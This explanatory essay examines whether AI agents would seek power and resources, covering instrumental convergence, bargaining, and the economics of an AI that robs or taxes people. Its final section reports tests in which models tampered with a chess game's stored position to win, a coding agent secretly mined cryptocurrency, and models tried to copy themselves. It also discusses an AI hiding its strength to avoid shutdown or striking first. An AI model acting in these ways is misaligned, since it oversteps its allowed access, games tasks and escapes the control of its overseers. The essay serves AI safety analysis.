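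Suppose an agent can take over a mine or leave it alone, and each choice leads to one possible future. If the agent's desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer either future.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that this ignores why people want a mine, which is to sell the metal and choose what to do with the money. If taking the mine leads to three possible futures and leaving it leads to one, the example becomes Turner's fork, and three-quarters of desires favour taking it. The bias Gallow identifies towards having more choices then supports gathering resources, but only when the resources widen the agent's choices. Taking a mine may narrow them if its owners fight back.

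Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but that the claim may not be much use for prediction. Without knowing an agent's goal, it can be hard to say which of two options gives it more power. A laboratory is more useful than a seat in parliament for some purposes and less useful for others. The claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a real chance of near-total power, since total power includes both the laboratory and the parliament. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also criticises the use of power-seeking theorems to make predictions about real AI systems.

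Random desires are probably a poor guide to the goals of real AI agents. A company that builds an agent to make money or do research gives it a goal for which resources are plainly useful, but the company can also train the agent not to steal.

### Half for certain, or a chance of everything

Whether an agent would fight for resources depends a good deal on how much it values each additional unit. Suppose 1,000,000 units are available to two agents. One can take half, or fight for an even chance of getting them all. If it loses, it gets 1 unit.

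| What the agent wants | Value of taking half | Value of the fight | Chance of winning at which it would fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many units as possible, all equally valuable | 500,000 | 500,000.5 | About 50% |
| More units, with each doubling equally valuable | 13.1 | 6.9 | About 95% |
| 1,000 units, with no use for more | Certain success | 50% chance of success | Only if sure to win |
| At least 600,000 units, with no use for fewer | Certain failure | 50% chance of success | Any chance at all |

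The first agent is almost indifferent between the two choices. Even a small loss from fighting would make it prefer peace. If a fight destroyed a tenth of the stock, for example, fighting would be worth only about 450,000. The second agent values the logarithm of what it gets, so the second half-million adds much less than the first. It would settle for half unless it was nearly certain to win.

A limit on what an agent wants makes peace easier only if the agent can reach that limit with its share. The last two agents both have limited goals, but only one is peaceful. The other needs 600,000 units and gains nothing from an equal split, just as none of the three jobs could finish in a third of a six-hour night.

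An agent with a limited goal can also use resources without limit. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. If the chance of an undetected mistake starts at 1 in 1,000 and each check halves it, the tenth check raises the chance of success by only about one in a million. An agent with no other goals would still run that check and then keep checking.

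This agent behaves badly only because extra checks use up nothing it values. If it gave the loss each check causes other people even a millionth of the weight it gives to success, it would stop after the ninth check. A little concern for others could therefore restrain an agent whose goal is nearly complete, but it would hardly restrain one that could still make trillions of paperclips.

### How plenty turns into scarcity

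The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people use, which seems to be enough for both people and a very ambitious AI. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that powerful machines would leave humanity alone for this reason.

An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible has unlimited demand for energy, so even the Sun's whole output would be too little. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of that output, but this sunlight could still be used to compute more digits. An agent that didn't care about people would weigh those extra digits against the effort of collecting the sunlight. The much larger supply elsewhere would affect this decision only if collecting from both places was difficult.

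In reply to Tipler, Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, enough to run a 100-watt bulb for more than 24 hours. They estimate that the plants and other living matter on it hold about 100 million joules more. People already make a surplus from these resources, so a more capable agent could probably do so too.

Diminishing returns don't make extra resources worthless, but they reduce what an agent would risk for them. The argument that an agent would take the Earth's resources anyway is therefore strongest if taking them is easy and safe. An agent with logarithmic preferences that already had the rest of the Sun's output would gain almost nothing from the Earth's share, so it wouldn't accept even a small risk of war to get it.

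An agent that cares only about one planet might still want resources from beyond it. Bostrom suggests that it could use them to build stronger defences, or computers to work out how best to run the planet. If its probes could copy themselves, it would need to build and launch only one. He expects many kinds of agent to find such expansion worthwhile if they face no serious rivals, but adds that the reasoning may change when they do. For example, if others have already claimed the nearby stars, a latecomer may have nothing to gain by setting out.

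Global scarcity could also emerge without any agent that wants everything. If human energy use grew by 3% a year, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth after about 300 years and the Sun's entire output after about 1,000. Spreading into space couldn't sustain such growth forever, because nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of the universe eventually puts distant galaxies out of reach. Demand might stop growing long before it reached these limits, much as population growth has slowed in many rich countries.

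### Robbing, taxing and trading

An agent that wants all of people's resources may still get more by leaving them some. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that does not care about human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. If punishing theft takes few enough resources that the government's threat to do it is credible, the AI does better to buy the zinc. Cases where the AI is too strong to punish are harder.

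Suppose such an AI can either seize all the zinc this year, worth 100, or take 40 every year and leave people enough to make mining worthwhile. If it seizes everything, people have little reason to keep mining, and it gets only 10 a year afterwards. If it values each year's zinc at 90% of the previous year's, taking 40 a year is worth 400 in total and seizing everything is worth only 190. At 50%, the totals are 80 and 110, so it seizes everything. The break-even point is about 67%. Thompson argues that an AI with no natural lifespan would probably be patient, and would therefore behave more like a tax-collecting dictator than a raider.

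People are in a stronger position if several AIs control different places and people can move between them, because an AI that takes too much loses production to its rivals. This protection disappears if the AIs collude or if one becomes much stronger than the rest.

People may have some influence even over an AI that has only one chance to rob them. They could mine only enough zinc for themselves until the AI paid in advance for more, since it can't steal what nobody has mined. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's research on precolonial west central Africa, where people traded with bandits on credit.

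All of these arrangements depend on people producing something that the AI can't get more cheaply without them. If it could replace the miners with machines and keep 60 a year, robbery would bring in 100 at once and 60 a year afterwards, which beats taxation no matter how patient the AI is. A more patient AI would be worse for people, because it would be more willing to spend money on machines that replace them.

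Thompson's answer is *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI that could design spacecraft might leave zinc mining to people, because it couldn't use the same computing time for both. That is a good reason to trade with people who keep their land, but a less convincing reason to let them keep it, since the AI might build more computers on the land and do both jobs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise expect a powerful agent to trade only while it gains more from trade than from force.

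These peaceful outcomes are not always good, even if they avoid human extinction. Thompson accepts that his argument would also apply to an AI that enslaved people and kept them healthy only because healthy people produce more.

### A bigger total

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could make cooperation more attractive by making everyone vastly richer. He was thinking mainly of people and countries competing over AI's benefits, but the argument could apply to AI agents too.

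Suppose a country has 10 of the world's 100 units of resources, and peaceful development would multiply the total by 1,000. The country would then have 10,000 units with its existing share, or 90,000 if it raised its share to 90%. On a logarithmic scale, growth alone raises the value of its resources from 2.3 to 9.2, and taking most of everyone else's share would raise it only to 11.4. If a failed attempt left the country with 1 unit, it would need about an 81% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. In practice it might need a much better chance, because a war could destroy the growth it was trying to capture.

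Drexler's argument works less well for an agent that values all units equally, such as a paperclip maximiser, than for people, who tend to care less about each extra pound as they get richer. For the maximiser, 90,000 units are nine times as good as 10,000, just as 90 are nine times as good as 10, so getting richer through growth doesn't weaken its desire for a larger share.

### Would people and AI go to war?

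*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies the bargaining theory of war to conflict between people and AI. Goldstein considers AI systems with roughly human abilities, so both sides would have something to lose, as the two states on the river did. A deal would usually be better for both than war, but Goldstein thinks people and AI would have particular trouble making one.

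Part of the trouble is that people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to tell from its inner workings what it intends. An AI might exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide its strength for fear of being shut down. People and the AI might also interpret the same evidence differently.

The other difficulty is a commitment problem, which arises because AI abilities can improve quickly. People have a reason to restrict an AI or shut it down before it becomes much stronger, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to act first. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI improves, measuring its abilities better, and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions. With the law professor Peter Salib, he has also proposed letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose by fighting.

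AI might also keep some promises more easily than governments do. Bostrom suggests that an agent could change its own goals so that it valued keeping its word, then let others inspect the change. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, describes an agent that makes its threats believable by giving itself a desire to retaliate. Both methods require the other side to read the agent's goals, which Goldstein doubts people can do. The methods might work better between two AI systems than between an AI and a person.

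A bargain also gives the weaker side less as the gap in strength widens. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war over 100 units, and each side would lose 1 unit by fighting. The AI's expected gain from war is 98 units and people's is 0, so both sides could accept any split that gives the AI between 98 and 100. Both sides have a reason to avoid war, but people would get at most 2 units. They would get more only if the AI cared about them, or if they had made an enforceable deal while they were stronger.

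### What tested models have done

The closest parallel to Omohundro's chess robot appeared in 2025, when Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against a powerful chess program. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some reasoning models often tampered with the game instead of playing it out, for instance by replacing the stored position with a winning one. They worked around an obstacle, much as Omohundro predicted. But their task was to win one game, and they didn't gather money or computers for future ones.

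A technical report on ROME, a coding agent developed by researchers linked to Alibaba, describes a more direct case of taking resources. During training, security alerts led the researchers to find that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which its tasks called for. Mining diverts computing power and can earn money, so it looks like the resource acquisition that Omohundro described. However, the researchers published only a short account, which doesn't establish that the agent planned to use the money for anything. An agent that tries many commands during training might start mining without a long-term plan.

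*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of language models on tasks that might lead them to pursue intermediate goals of this kind. In some cases, a model given the task of making money tried to copy itself. Such tests can show that a model connects a goal with a means, but the model may only be continuing a familiar story, as with the foragers that attacked when starving.

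The agents that shut each other down in Anthropic's shared folder are better evidence of rivalry in ordinary work, since nobody had set up a test. But they were competing only for things they could use in their current task. The worldwide shortage of computing power in 2026 is much weaker evidence, because companies and their customers, not AI agents, wanted the chips.

These cases support the modest claim that when resources or control seem useful for a task, an agent may take them without being offered them. They provide little evidence about what an agent would do with far more resources than the task required. The argument that agents will compete over everything depends on an agent that keeps acquiring resources over a long period for a goal it never finishes, and that can take resources from people more easily than it can trade for them.

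Researchers could partly test whether an agent's demand for resources is limited by giving it a task that it can clearly finish and making extra computing power easily available. If the agent took more only while the task was incomplete, its demand would be limited in practice. If it kept taking more afterwards, they could make each extra unit reduce what another agent has, then measure the smallest gain for which it would continue.
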